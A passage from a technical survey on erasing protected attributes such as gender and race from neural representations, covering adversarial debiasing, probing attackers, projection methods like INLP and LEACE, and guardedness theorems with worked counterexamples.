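It is less clear how much of the gap in the tweet classifiers came from the adversary lagging behind a changing encoder. Elazar and Goldberg tried restarting the adversary from random weights at intervals, and also tried training it for a while before its gradient reached the encoder. Neither worked better than their other attempts. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because a restarted adversary has to relearn everything and the advantage of early training soon fades.

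Elazar and Goldberg also found a simpler possible cause. The tweets that attackers consistently classified contained rarer words than the tweets on which attackers split evenly. The encoder has few chances to adjust how it represents a rare word, so some information may never have been removed. But word vectors can't be the main cause. An attacker reached 59.3% on an encoder that combined untreated word vectors with a treated LSTM, and 67.8% on one that combined treated word vectors with an untreated LSTM.

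### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by enlarging its hidden layer from 300 units to as many as 8,000, varying λ from 0.5 to 5, and training with up to ten adversaries at once.

For sentiment and race, the attacker was slightly more accurate with every larger adversary than with the original, scoring between 56.2% and 58.1%. Raising λ to 3 increased the attacker's accuracy to 60.2%, the highest for this pair, even though the adversary's accuracy in that run was only 0.1 points from 50%, closer than in any other. An engineer who chose the encoder whose adversary scored closest to 50% would therefore have picked the one that leaked the most information about race.

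Using five adversaries worked best for race, lowering the attacker's accuracy to 54.8%. The best results for the other attributes were 54.1% for gender, also with five adversaries, and 53.2% for age, with λ set to 5. The age setting lowered task accuracy by almost six points. Adversaries that start from different random weights may still learn much the same thing, so later ensembles add a penalty that forces them to differ.

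Strengthening the adversarial training further soon stopped the classifier from learning at all. Sentiment accuracy stayed at 50% when λ was 5, and the classifier also failed to learn the task with ten adversaries. *BLIND* (2022), a paper on removing bias without demographic labels, similarly found adversarial training too unstable to be practical in early attempts.

Elazar and Goldberg also built a training set in which race was correlated with sentiment, as a protected attribute often is with a real task. The attacker predicted race with 73.5% accuracy without an adversary and 60.6% with one. Its accuracy was higher with larger adversaries (63.8% to 69.4%) and with two adversaries (70.8%), but five adversaries lowered it to 58.6%. Elazar and Goldberg trained and tested the attackers on balanced data, because otherwise an attacker could have predicted race well from sentiment alone.

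### Attackers that failed on new text

In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited*, Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues (2019) asked what the attackers had learned. Some clues to gender, such as the phrase "as a mother", work in almost any text. Others work only in one kind of text, and some are coincidences in a particular set of tweets. If an attacker relies on such coincidences, its success is weak evidence of how the classifier will behave after release.

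They used the original code to repeat the mention-prediction experiments for gender and age, and trained the attackers only on tweets by people who had written none of the test tweets. They then tested the same attackers on other datasets without retraining them.

| Test text | Age, untreated | Age, adversary | Gender, untreated | Gender, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same collection, new authors | 67.86% | 53.45% | 56.79% | 53.74% |
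| Tweets by 100 other authors | – | – | 50.92% | 52.57% |
| Another set of labeled tweets | – | – | 51.63% | 50.74% |
| Blogs | 50.63% | 55.12% | 50.85% | 49.95% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.03% | 50.26% | 50.44% | 49.28% |
| Other social media | 50.32% | 50.16% | 50.34% | 48.34% |

Outside the original collection, almost every score is near 50%, including scores in the untreated columns. An attacker that identified age correctly 67.86% of the time in the original collection did no better than chance on hotel reviews, although nobody had tried to remove age from that encoder. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the original experiment had not established that these encoders were biased with respect to gender or age, with or without an adversary. They also showed 28 people the tweets for which the attackers had predicted the writer's gender most confidently, and these people couldn't tell the men's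 tweets from the women's.

This is a serious objection to the gender and age results, but the evidence for it has gaps. An engineer who found 58.5% leakage in such an encoder might spend months removing a pattern that exists only in the tweets of 436 people. However, no new Twitter sample had age labels, so the age attackers were tested only on other kinds of writing, and the change of genre alone could have made them fail. On blogs, their accuracy after adversarial training was well above chance, and higher than without it. The 52.57% accuracy for gender on tweets by 100 other authors is also hard to dismiss as noise if the sample size is taken as 49,600 tweets, though easier if it is taken as 100 people.

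A larger difficulty is that an attacker can fail on new text for two reasons. The representations of hotel reviews may contain no information about age, or they may encode it differently from the tweets the attacker was trained on. Only training a new attacker on the reviews could show which is true. Barrett and colleagues argue that leakage confined to one sample would not bias the model's decisions on others. Their argument has some merit, since the head, like their attackers, is fixed after training. If the head had learned to use an accidental clue to gender, that clue would stop tracking gender on new text. But the head could also respond to features that happen to correlate with gender only in the new text, which an attacker trained on the old tweets would miss. The direct test is to compare the head's predictions for men and women on the new text.

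Barrett and colleagues did not retest race, which had produced the largest leaks. Dialect is probably a more stable clue than whatever gave away gender, and the 59.7% on unseen tweets supports this. But those tweets came from the same collection and had the same kind of estimated labels, so they don't meet the standard the follow-up applied to gender and age.

Barrett and colleagues don't dispute the 2018 paper's main finding, that adversarial training doesn't always remove bias, and call their own results "orthogonal" to it. Their new attackers again beat chance on the original collection, so the follow-up gives no reason to trust the adversary's own score more.

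### Testing an attacker

An engineer should therefore ignore the adversary's score, freeze the encoder and train new attackers from random weights, including at least one as flexible as the classifier's head. *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification* (2021) includes this step, using a separate probing network to check the representation.

She should test the attackers on people who appear in neither the encoder's training data nor the attackers', and then on text from the setting where the classifier will be used. If an attacker fails on that text, she should train another on part of it before concluding that the attribute is absent. She should also run the same tests on an untreated encoder. Without that comparison, Barrett and colleagues might have credited the adversary with the near-chance results on hotel reviews.

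Software can partly automate the choice of attacker. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) used a program that searches over many kinds of model and their settings, and ran it about 110,000 times on representations from eight removal methods and six datasets. One method, a classifier trained with gradient reversal, made decisions on the COMPAS data about defendants that looked fair by the usual measures, but the search still recovered the protected attribute from its representation. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a classification head that is bad at its task can look fair, because poor predictions follow neither the true label nor the attributes that correlate with it.

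### Have later adversaries passed?

Recent experiments have mostly reproduced the 2018 result. In *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict the age of mice from gene activity while an adversary tried to identify attributes such as the dataset a sample came from. The adversary's loss rose and then leveled off, as it should if the removal had worked, but a logistic regression trained afterward still recovered considerable information about these attributes. It usually recovered less when the adversary had more weight.

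In *FairSplit*, Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026) trained new probes on several debiased networks. On Adult, a standard set of census records, a nonlinear probe identified the protected attribute with 80.1% accuracy after adversarial debiasing and 79.1% without it. A linear probe's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 80.0% with debiasing, so the attribute had become easier to read. This is weaker evidence than the tweet experiment, because some adversaries of this type are trained on a model's predictions and don't directly train the model to remove the attribute from its representation.

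Methods that discard or blur information have done better. In the search by Cerrato and colleagues, attackers came close to chance on networks that add randomness to the representation or round it to a few values, provided that removal was given enough weight. If every layer is deterministic and gives different outputs for different inputs, the input can in principle be reconstructed from h, along with everything it reveals about the attribute. Training such a network can make that information harder to extract but can't destroy it. Rounding and randomness can destroy it by making different inputs indistinguishable. Some common layers also merge inputs, so this result doesn't apply to them, but a gradient-reversal network built with them still leaked information about the attribute.

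*FairNVT* (2026) adds noise to the part of an image representation that carries the protected attribute. Attackers with more hidden layers recovered more of the attribute than the standard attacker did, but it was still much harder to predict than before. Cerrato and colleagues used tables of personal records, so their results don't show whether rounding or noise could hide an author's dialect without also erasing what the tweet is about.

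## Word vectors with their gender directions projected out

Projection applies a fixed formula to finished representations, so one can prove what it removes, unlike adversarial training, where the adversary has to keep adjusting to a changing encoder.

Researchers developed the main projection methods on word vectors. A word vector is a list of a few hundred numbers that represents one word. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe compute word vectors based on which words appear near each other in a large collection of text, so words with similar meanings get similar vectors. Engineers still use the projection methods, although language models have replaced fixed word vectors in most software and many of the early scores are now only of historical interest. Word vectors also make it easy to see what information each method fails to remove.

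### Deleting one direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word2vec vectors of 300 numbers each, computed from Google News articles. Such vectors can complete analogies by arithmetic. For example, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". Similar arithmetic turned "computer programmer" into "homemaker" and "doctor" into "nurse". GloVe vectors had much the same bias. The researchers scored occupations along the line between "she" and "he" in both sets of vectors, and the scores had a correlation of 0.81.

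To find a gender direction, they took ten pairs of words, such as "she" and "he" or "daughter" and "son", and subtracted one vector from the other in each pair. The ten differences were not parallel, so they used the single direction that accounts for most of the variation among them. Call it g, scaled to length one. For every word that isn't gendered by definition, they replaced the vector w with

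w′ = (w − (w·g)g) / ‖w − (w·g)g‖.

The numerator is an ordinary projection, and the denominator restores the vector's length to one. The projection score w′·g is then zero for every such word by construction, so checking it only confirms that the subtraction worked. A further step adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" until they differed only along g. Since "babysit" no longer has a component along g, it is then equally close to both.

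The projection appeared to work. The share of the 150 strongest she–he analogies that crowd workers judged to be stereotypes fell from 19% to 6%. The vectors now completed "he is to doctor as she is to" with "physician". Scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed.

Bolukbasi and colleagues knew that gender could also connect neutral words to one another. "Receptionist" was much closer to "softball" than to "football", and they attributed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball" to the gender direction. After the projection, "receptionist" and "waitress" were no longer among the five occupations at the softball end of the softball-to-football scale, but "bookkeeper" still was. They had no way to measure such connections across the whole vocabulary.

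### Why the words stay grouped

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested word2vec vectors with the gender direction projected out. They also tested GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender information in the last number of each vector so that users can drop that number. They labeled words male or female by how the original vectors projected onto the gender direction, then tried to recover those labels from the modified vectors.

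| Test | word2vec, untreated | word2vec, projected | GloVe, untreated | GN-GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two clusters match the labels | 99.9% | 92.5% | 100% | 85.6% |
| Nonlinear attacker's accuracy | 98.25% | 88.88% | 98.65% | 96.53% |
| Correlation of neighbors with original score | 0.741 | 0.686 | 0.773 | 0.736 |

For the clustering test, a program sorted the 500 most male and 500 most female words into two groups without seeing the labels. The attacker trained on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and guessed the gender of the other 4,000. The last row compares each word's original projection score with the share of male words among its nearest neighbors.

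The words stay grouped because one direction contributes very little to the similarity between most words. The similarity of two vectors w and v is w·v, which splits into two parts:

w·v = (w·g)(v·g) + w⊥·v⊥,

where w⊥ and v⊥ are what remains of the vectors after projection. Deleting g removes only the product (w·g)(v·g). Among 327 occupations, Bolukbasi and colleagues found an average projection score of 0.08 in size. Two occupations with that score lose 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 of similarity, on a scale where a word's similarity to itself is 1. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Texts about caregiving mention women more often, so a word's subject matter still gives away its former gender score.

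The clustering result also shows that the projection left linear information about gender behind. Assigning each point to the nearer of two centers divides the points with a flat boundary, as a linear classifier does, so some linear rule could still label 92.5% of those 1,000 words correctly. A linear probe would have detected that information, even though the projection score was zero for every word.

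These tests may partly measure meaning. The test words were the most extreme in the vocabulary, such as "petite" and "burly", and any method that preserves meaning must keep "nurse" near "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg worry that a classifier trained on biased hiring records could learn to favor résumés with words typical of men, even if its input contains no explicitly gendered words. Their results show that the treated vectors would allow this, but they didn't train such a classifier.

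### Projecting until a linear attacker fails

In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) replaced the hand-picked direction with learned ones. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), is the repeated probing and projection that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues later used on the language model BERT. Each round trains a linear classifier on the current vectors and projects out its weight vector, or vectors if there are more than two groups. The rounds stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common group.

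After each round, that round's classifier gives every word the same score, so it can no longer tell the groups apart. Each new weight vector is at right angles to the earlier ones, so later rounds don't undo the earlier projections. The rounds combine into a single matrix that engineers can apply to new vectors.

Ravfogel and colleagues tested INLP on GloVe vectors for 7,500 male-leaning, 7,500 female-leaning and 7,500 neutral words. At first, a linear classifier could tell the male-leaning words from the female-leaning words perfectly. Its accuracy fell to 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP and to 49.3% after 35. Projecting out the ten differences between hand-picked word pairs lowered it only to 80.7%. The comparison may favor INLP somewhat, because INLP trains a three-group classifier with three weight vectors in each round, so ten rounds could remove up to 30 directions. Still, removing the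 hand-picked differences clearly left much of the gender information that a linear classifier could use.

The overlap between two clusters and the gender labels also fell, from 100% to 0.31% on a standard measure. This adds little to the linear result, because a linear classifier can find any division that clustering into two groups can find.

Two other tests were less favorable. A neural network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. For a list of professions, the correlation between a word's original gender score and the gender of its neighbors fell only from 0.852 to 0.734. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that "chemist" would still count as male by this measure if it stayed near other scientific professions that leaned male before the projection, even if its own vector contained no gender information. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that bias remains,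 though the neural network's accuracy is strong evidence that the vectors still contain information about gender.

### Linear guardedness means equal averages

INLP can take many rounds and damage the representation. Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, tried using it to remove part-of-speech information from BERT. After twenty rounds had removed 360 dimensions, a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than always guessing the most common one. They then worked out exactly what condition a linear eraser must meet, and found that a single step is enough to meet it.

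They aim for linear guardedness, which means that no linear predictor w·h + b of the attribute A beats the best constant prediction under any convex loss. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. Squared error and the logistic loss, which most probes minimize, are convex.

Belrose and colleagues proved that a representation h is linearly guarded exactly when every group has the same mean representation, or equivalently, when each number in h has zero covariance with A. When there are two groups, m₀ and m₁ are their means.

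Suppose the means are equal, with m₀ = m₁ = m. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. Within each group a, therefore,

E[L(w·h + b, a) | A = a] ≥ L(w·m + b, a).

The right-hand side is the loss from giving everyone the same prediction, w·m + b. Averaging over the groups shows that every linear predictor does no better than some constant prediction.

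Now suppose instead that no linear predictor beats a constant. This must be true for the logistic loss in particular. If a share p of people have A = 1, the best constant gives everyone the probability p, with w = 0. Since no small change to w can lower the loss from there, the gradient with respect to w must be zero. That gradient is

E[(p − A)h] = −p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

Both groups contain someone, so p(1 − p) isn't zero, and the means must be equal.

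To equalize the means of two groups, it is enough to project out the difference between them, m₁ − m₀. But this isn't the smallest edit that works. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, finds the linear edit that changes the representations least on average, measured by squared distance:

r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − E[h]).

The formula subtracts the mean from h and multiplies by W, which rescales the data so that every direction varies equally and no two directions are correlated. P keeps only the part that covaries with the attribute, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from h. For two groups, with d = m₁ − m₀ and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, it simplifies to

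r(h) = h − d · [dᵀΣ⁻¹(h − E[h])] / [dᵀΣ⁻¹d].

The edit moves each representation parallel to the line through the two group means, m₁ and m₀. It maps both means to the same point, so the two groups have the same mean after the edit.

An example in the paper's appendix shows why the rescaling helps. Let h₁ be −1 or +1 at random, let the attribute A independently be −1 or +1, and let h₂ = h₁ + A. The means of the two groups defined by A differ only in h₂. An ordinary projection sets h₂ to zero, and the average squared change is 2. LEACE sets h₂ equal to h₁, which removes A and keeps the rest, and the average squared change is 1.

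LEACE removed one direction from BERT's representations of short biographies, which reduced a logistic regression's accuracy at predicting gender to chance. INLP didn't reduce accuracy to chance in the same comparison. LEACE's guarantee is exact only for the data used to compute the group means. On new people, the group means will differ slightly, and more so if the original sample was small or unrepresentative.

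### Equal averages and unequal decisions

Belrose and colleagues write that LEACE "provably prevents all linear classifiers from detecting a concept". This is true for convex losses, but it is not a guarantee about decisions, although it's easy to read it as one.

Suppose the representation is a single number and there are as many men as women. The number is −2 for half of the men and +2 for the other half, and −1 for half of the women and +1 for the other half. Both groups have a mean of zero, so the representation is linearly guarded. A logistic probe fitted to these data gives the number zero weight and predicts a 50% chance of being a man for everyone.

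Suppose a bank lends to anyone whose number is above 1.5. It accepts half of the men and none of the women. Someone who sees only the decisions can guess "man" for everyone accepted and "woman" for everyone rejected. These guesses are right for half of the men and all of the women, or 75% of the time.

The bank's rule is an ordinary linear classifier, a weighted sum with a cutoff. The probe fails to find it because the logistic loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the score for "man" is x − 1.5, the men at −2 get a score of −3.5, which is badly wrong. The average loss is 1.14, compared with 0.69 for the constant guess, although the rule is right 75% of the time and the constant guess only 50%. Accuracy counts every mistake equally, so it isn't a convex loss and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

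The paper also proves that linear guardedness is equivalent to "statistical parity" for linear predictors. Here statistical parity means equal average scores, whereas demographic parity requires equal acceptance rates. In the example, the average score is zero for both men and women, but their acceptance rates are 50% and 0%.

Equal averages can hide smaller differences in the same way. Suppose a credit score follows a bell curve with a mean of zero for both men and women, but its standard deviation is 1.5 for men and 1 for women. A bank that accepts everyone above zero accepts half of each group, but one that accepts only people above 2 accepts 9.1% of the men and 2.3% of the women. Differences in spread therefore matter most when a classifier selects a small share of people.

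Equal group means don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5, because AUROC depends on the order of the scores, not their averages. If three-quarters of the men score −1, a quarter score +3, and every woman scores 0, both means are zero, but a random woman scores higher than a random man 75% of the time.

*Null It Out* uses a stricter definition, which requires that no linear classifier be more accurate than always guessing the majority class. The −2/+2 data fail that test. But INLP searches for directions by training support vector machines or logistic regressions, which minimize convex losses. On these data, this training would yield no direction to remove, so INLP would stop with the information still there.

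In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) proved that a yes-or-no linear classifier can't leak a guarded attribute through its decisions. The −2/+2 example doesn't contradict this theorem, which assumes the attribute is guarded against predictors whose outputs are cut off at a threshold, because the example's data don't meet that assumption. They also showed that the guarantee can fail for classifiers with more than two classes.

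An engineer who has equalized the group means should therefore also compare acceptance rates between groups, at the threshold the classifier will actually use.

### Nonlinear attackers on the erased vectors

A nonlinear attacker would do even better on the −2/+2 data, because squaring the number gives 4 for every man and 1 for every woman, which identifies everyone's gender. Real word vectors also seem to contain nonlinear gender information, since a neural network reached 85.0% accuracy after INLP.

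Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2023), in *Shielded Representations*, extended INLP to remove some of it. Their method, iterative gradient-based projection or IGBP, trains a small neural network f whose score is positive for one group and negative for the other. It then moves each vector to the boundary where the network can't decide:

x′ = x − f(x)∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖².

The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction in which the score rises fastest. If f is linear, the gradient is the weight vector and the formula reduces to INLP's projection. If f is a network with one hidden layer and a piecewise linear activation such as ReLU, it follows a different linear rule in each region of the space, and the method projects each vector using the rule for its region. A step can overshoot into a region with a different rule. After moving the vectors, the method trains a new network on them and repeats the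 process.

Iskander and colleagues compared IGBP with three other erasure methods on the GloVe vectors from *Null It Out*, using only the male and female words. They trained new attackers on each method's output. Two of the other methods were RLACE, which learns a projection by training against a linear adversary, and kernelized concept erasure, a nonlinear extension of RLACE.

| Eraser | Linear attacker | Nonlinear attacker |
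|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| INLP | 55.03% | 94.42% |
| RLACE | 53.80% | 92.53% |
| Kernelized concept erasure | 60.01% | 96.20% |
| IGBP | 56.56% | 69.89% |

The linear attacker is nearly equally accurate after INLP, RLACE and IGBP. IGBP does far better than the others against the nonlinear attacker, though that attacker's accuracy of 69.89% is still well above chance. The comparison is fair to the other methods because the nonlinear attacker was a support vector machine, not the kind of network that IGBP trains against. LEACE wasn't included, but Belrose and colleagues found RLACE's solution very close to LEACE's, so LEACE would probably have done about as badly as RLACE against the nonlinear attacker.

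The 94.42% for INLP conflicts with an earlier result. In a footnote to their 2020 paper, Ravfogel and colleagues reported that the same type of nonlinear attacker fell to chance on these vectors after INLP. The attacker's settings may explain the difference. It classifies words by the distances between them, and each round of projection shrinks those distances, so an attacker that isn't adjusted to the new scale can fail to tell the words apart. Whatever the cause, the neural network in the 2020 experiment could still recover the information, so the other attacker's failure is weak evidence that INLP removed it.

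IGBP can't combine its rounds into one matrix, so software has to run every new vector through the whole series of networks. It had little effect on meaning, as the correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.400 to 0.387, about the same as for INLP.

### Predictions made from erased representations

Word vectors don't make predictions by themselves, so the researchers who developed these methods also tested them on classifiers. Belrose and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from BERT's representations of their biographies. LEACE reduced the classifier's true positive rate gap between men and women, averaged over professions, from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier to the erased representations, accuracy rose to 78.1% and the gap rose to 0.158. The representations were linearly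 guarded both times, but the classifier's new weights undid most of the reduction in the gap.

The gap can return because it compares men and women within a single profession. LEACE makes the average man's representation equal to the average woman's, but the average male nurse's can still differ from the average female nurse's. Ravfogel and colleagues anticipated this problem, so in their test on biographies they trained each round's gender classifier on people from one randomly chosen profession. With BERT's representations, the gap fell from 0.184 to 0.095 even after they refitted the profession classifier, but accuracy also fell, from 80.9% to 75.2%.

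Iskander and colleagues ran a similar test on tweets, using a linear classifier to predict sentiment. The race labels were again based on dialect.

| Eraser | Sentiment accuracy | True positive rate gap, in points | Neural attacker's accuracy on race |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.89% | 30.19 | 75.67% |
| INLP | 69.59% | 17.59 | 62.28% |
| RLACE | 72.98% | 13.53 | 61.92% |
| Kernelized concept erasure | 72.92% | 29.25 | 73.63% |
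| IGBP | 72.87% | 9.23 | 56.53% |

RLACE more than halved the gap while lowering the classifier's accuracy by one point, so linear erasure can help a great deal when the classifier is also linear. In this test, the methods rank in the same order by gap and by the attacker's accuracy. But the attacker was almost equally accurate against INLP and RLACE, even though their gaps differed by four points, so the attacker's accuracy is only a rough guide to how unequal the predictions will be.

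Later layers of a deep network may still use information that a linear predictor can't. Belrose and colleagues therefore also applied LEACE at every layer in turn, recomputing it each time on the edited output of the previous layer. They tested this by erasing part-of-speech information from language models. The prediction error of Meta's LLaMA 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69, so the model evidently depends on linear information about parts of speech. Using an orthogonal projection instead of LEACE raised the error to 3.24, which would have greatly exaggerated that dependence. Belrose and colleagues leave open whether a network trained under such erasure would learn to encode the attribute nonlinearly instead.

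### Linear erasure in 2025 and 2026

LEACE is still the usual choice for linear erasure. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) uses it as the main method for removing an attribute from a whole dataset, but includes nonlinear attackers in its tests. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes INLP, RLACE and LEACE as protecting only against linear adversaries.

Recent linear methods are designed to preserve more of the information useful for the task. SPLINCE equalizes the group means as LEACE does, but also keeps the covariance between the representation and the task label the same. This matters when the direction that separates men from women also helps predict their professions, since LEACE would remove part of that useful signal. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) shows that one framework based on covariances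 yields the constraints of both methods. Both methods constrain only means and covariances, so they would leave the −2/+2 data unchanged.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, apply LEACE and then learn a projection that makes the entire distribution of representations, not just the mean, as similar as possible across groups. They tested the projection with and without LEACE on GloVe vectors with gender labels like those in the earlier experiments. Without LEACE and with 75 dimensions kept, a nonlinear attacker reached 57.3% accuracy. With LEACE applied first and 125 dimensions kept, the attacker reached 51.8%. They explain that matching distributions approximately doesn't force the means to be equal, so a strong linear signal can survive unless LEACE removes it.

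An accuracy of 51.8% is a large improvement on the 94.42% that a nonlinear attacker reached after INLP, although the data and attackers weren't identical. The vectors did lose some meaning, as their correlation with human ratings of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.64. The results on tweets were worse. With only 15 dimensions kept, an attacker still predicted race with 57.2% accuracy, and sentiment accuracy fell from 75.8% to 70.2%. Saillenfest and Lemberger's explanation is that the network encodes some attributes nonlinearly, and a projection can remove those only by deleting many dimensions.

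Belrose and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that nobody can hide an attribute from every nonlinear attacker without damaging the representation, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, like the intercepted message in Xu and colleagues' example. Recent attempts at nonlinear erasure include kernel-based methods such as the one in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026). *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* offers a guarantee against nonlinear attackers if an encoder's output is independent of the attribute and a decoder can rebuild the original representation from that output and the attribute. In practice, training can only approximate this independence.

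## A classifier with many classes that recovers an erased attribute

Engineers often erase an attribute from the last representation before the head, which is a linear layer. A head with more than two classes can still reveal almost all of the attribute, even when ordinary linear probes on the same represent ​ation find almost nothing. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) built such heads in *Linear Guardedness and its Implications*, an early draft of *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*. They also proved that a head with two classes can't reveal the attribute if the representation meets a strict condition. Their results showed a flaw in an earlier paper that Ravfogel and Goldberg co-wrote, *Null It Out*, which relied on the argument that a linear head can't use anything that a linear probe can't find.

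### Information that a limited predictor can use

Their theorems use V-information, a measure that Xu and colleagues introduced. V is a family of predictors, such as all logistic regressions. Each predictor f reads the representation h and gives a probability for each value of the attribute A. Its loss is −log of the probability it gave to the true value. The lowest expected loss in the family is

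H_V(A | h) = inf over f in V of E[−log f(A | h)].

H_V(A) is the lowest expected loss for predictors that ignore h. The V-information is the improvement from reading h:

I_V(h → A) = H_V(A) − H_V(A | h).

With base-2 logarithms, loss is measured in bits. If half of the people are men, a predictor that always outputs 50% has a loss of 1 bit, and a perfect predictor has a loss of 0. V-information therefore ranges from 0 to 1 bit for logistic regressions. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals mutual information.

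Mutual information is hard to estimate when h contains hundreds of numbers. Xu and colleagues proved that V-information is easier to estimate. If the family of predictors is simple enough, the error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples.

The data-processing inequality can fail for V-information. In the −2/+2 example, the men's numbers are −2 and +2 and the women's are −1 and +1. Logistic regression gets 0 bits from these numbers but the full bit from their squares. Squaring adds no information about gender, but it does a step of the computation that logistic regression can't do. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses V-information to test datasets, compares this to how models learn more easily from embeddings than from short sequences of words.

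The inequality still holds if, for every predictor f in the family V, f(t(h)) is also in V when seen as a function of h. In that case, if A can be predicted from t(h) with a predictor in V, some predictor in V can predict it equally well from h. So a head can reveal an erased attribute only if applying some predictor in V to its decision gives a function of h outside V.

Ravfogel and colleagues call a representation guarded against V if I_V(h → A) is below some small number ε. Log-linear guardedness is the case where V is the family of logistic regressions. When ε is zero, log-linear guardedness is equivalent to the groups having equal means. This follows from the argument behind *LEACE*, which adopted the definition and extended it to all convex losses.

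A representation that hides an attribute from one family of classifiers may not hide it from another. Xu and colleagues trained representations of three standard datasets to hide a sensitive attribute from one type of neural network, then tried to recover the attribute with other types. The other types usually extracted more information about the attribute than the type used in training.

### Heads with two classes

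Suppose the head answers yes when w·h + b is positive and no otherwise, and an attacker sees only the answer. The two-class theorem covers discretized predictors, which give one group a probability of δ on one side of a linear boundary and 1 − δ on the other. If h is guarded against this family, so is the head's answer Ŷ:

if I_V(h → A) < ε, then I_V(Ŷ → A) < ε.

The proof shows that a discretized predictor in the family can match any attacker that sees only the head's yes-or-no answer. If the attacker guesses "man" for one answer and "woman" for the other, its guess changes exactly where the head's answer changes, at the boundary w·h + b = 0. A discretized predictor with that boundary makes the same guesses directly from h. If the attacker guesses the same group for both answers, a predictor with w = 0 can do that too. An attacker that got ε bits or more from Ŷ would therefore correspond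 to a predictor that got as much from h, which the assumption rules out.

Equal group means don't satisfy this assumption. In the −2/+2 data, consider a predictor that gives a 75% chance of "man" to numbers above 1.5 and a 75% chance of "woman" to the rest. It favors the right group for 75% of people, so its average loss is

0.75 × log₂(1/0.75) + 0.25 × log₂(1/0.25) = 0.81 bits.

That is 0.19 bits better than always answering 50%. The representation is therefore not guarded in the theorem's sense, even though no logistic regression can learn anything from it. The draft's abstract stated the two-class result without conditions, but the published abstract adds "under certain assumptions".

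The choice of δ also matters. If the same predictor answered with 99.9% confidence, its mistakes would raise its average loss to 2.49 bits, making it look worse than useless. Testing this assumption therefore requires trying several values of δ, as Ravfogel and colleagues did. They had no method for guarding a representation against discretized predictors, so their experiments used ordinary logistic regressions to remove gender as an approximation.

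They also proved that if the groups are equally large and no linear rule guesses the group with more than 50% + ε accuracy, the groups' acceptance rates under any two-class linear classifier differ by at most 2ε. In the −2/+2 data the best linear rule is right 75% of the time, so ε is 25 percentage points and the acceptance rates can differ by at most 50 points, which is the difference for the bank that lends to everyone above 1.5.

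This version can fail when one group is larger. Their counterexample amounts to 75 men and 25 women, with a classifier that accepts 60% of the men and 40% of the women. It accepts 45 men and 10 women and rejects 30 men and 15 women. Men are the majority of both the accepted and the rejected, so the most accurate guess is always "man", which is right 75% of the time with or without the decisions. An engineer who checks only whether a probe beats the majority guess would miss the 20-point difference in acceptance rates.

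A logistic regression judged by its loss would detect this difference, because the average decision is 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women, but it would miss the −2/+2 pattern, which an accuracy test can find. Engineers should therefore run both tests and weight the groups equally when they measure accuracy. In the example with 75 men, the best accuracy achievable from the decisions with equal weighting is 60%, compared with 50% for a constant guess.

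### Four classes and four quadrants

With more than two classes, the head can combine several boundaries. Ravfogel and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which h is one of four equally common points. Men are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and women are at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so the data are log-linearly guarded.

The four-class head in this example has the weight vectors (1, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Each class's score is the dot product of its weight vector and h, and the head predicts the class with the highest score.

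| h | Group | Class 1 score | Class 2 score | Class 3 score | Class 4 score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | Men | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | Women | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| (−1, −1) | Men | −2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | Women | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The classifier predicts the quadrant that contains h. A prediction of class 1 or 3 means that the person is a man, and a prediction of class 2 or 4 means that the person is a woman.

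The scores are linear in h, and each class's average score is 0 for both groups, so a logistic regression on the four scores learns nothing about gender. Choosing the highest score, however, is nonlinear. Class 1's score is 2 for half of the men and −2 for the other half, which averages to 0. But the head predicts class 1 only for the men with a score of 2, and the scores of −2 don't offset those predictions.

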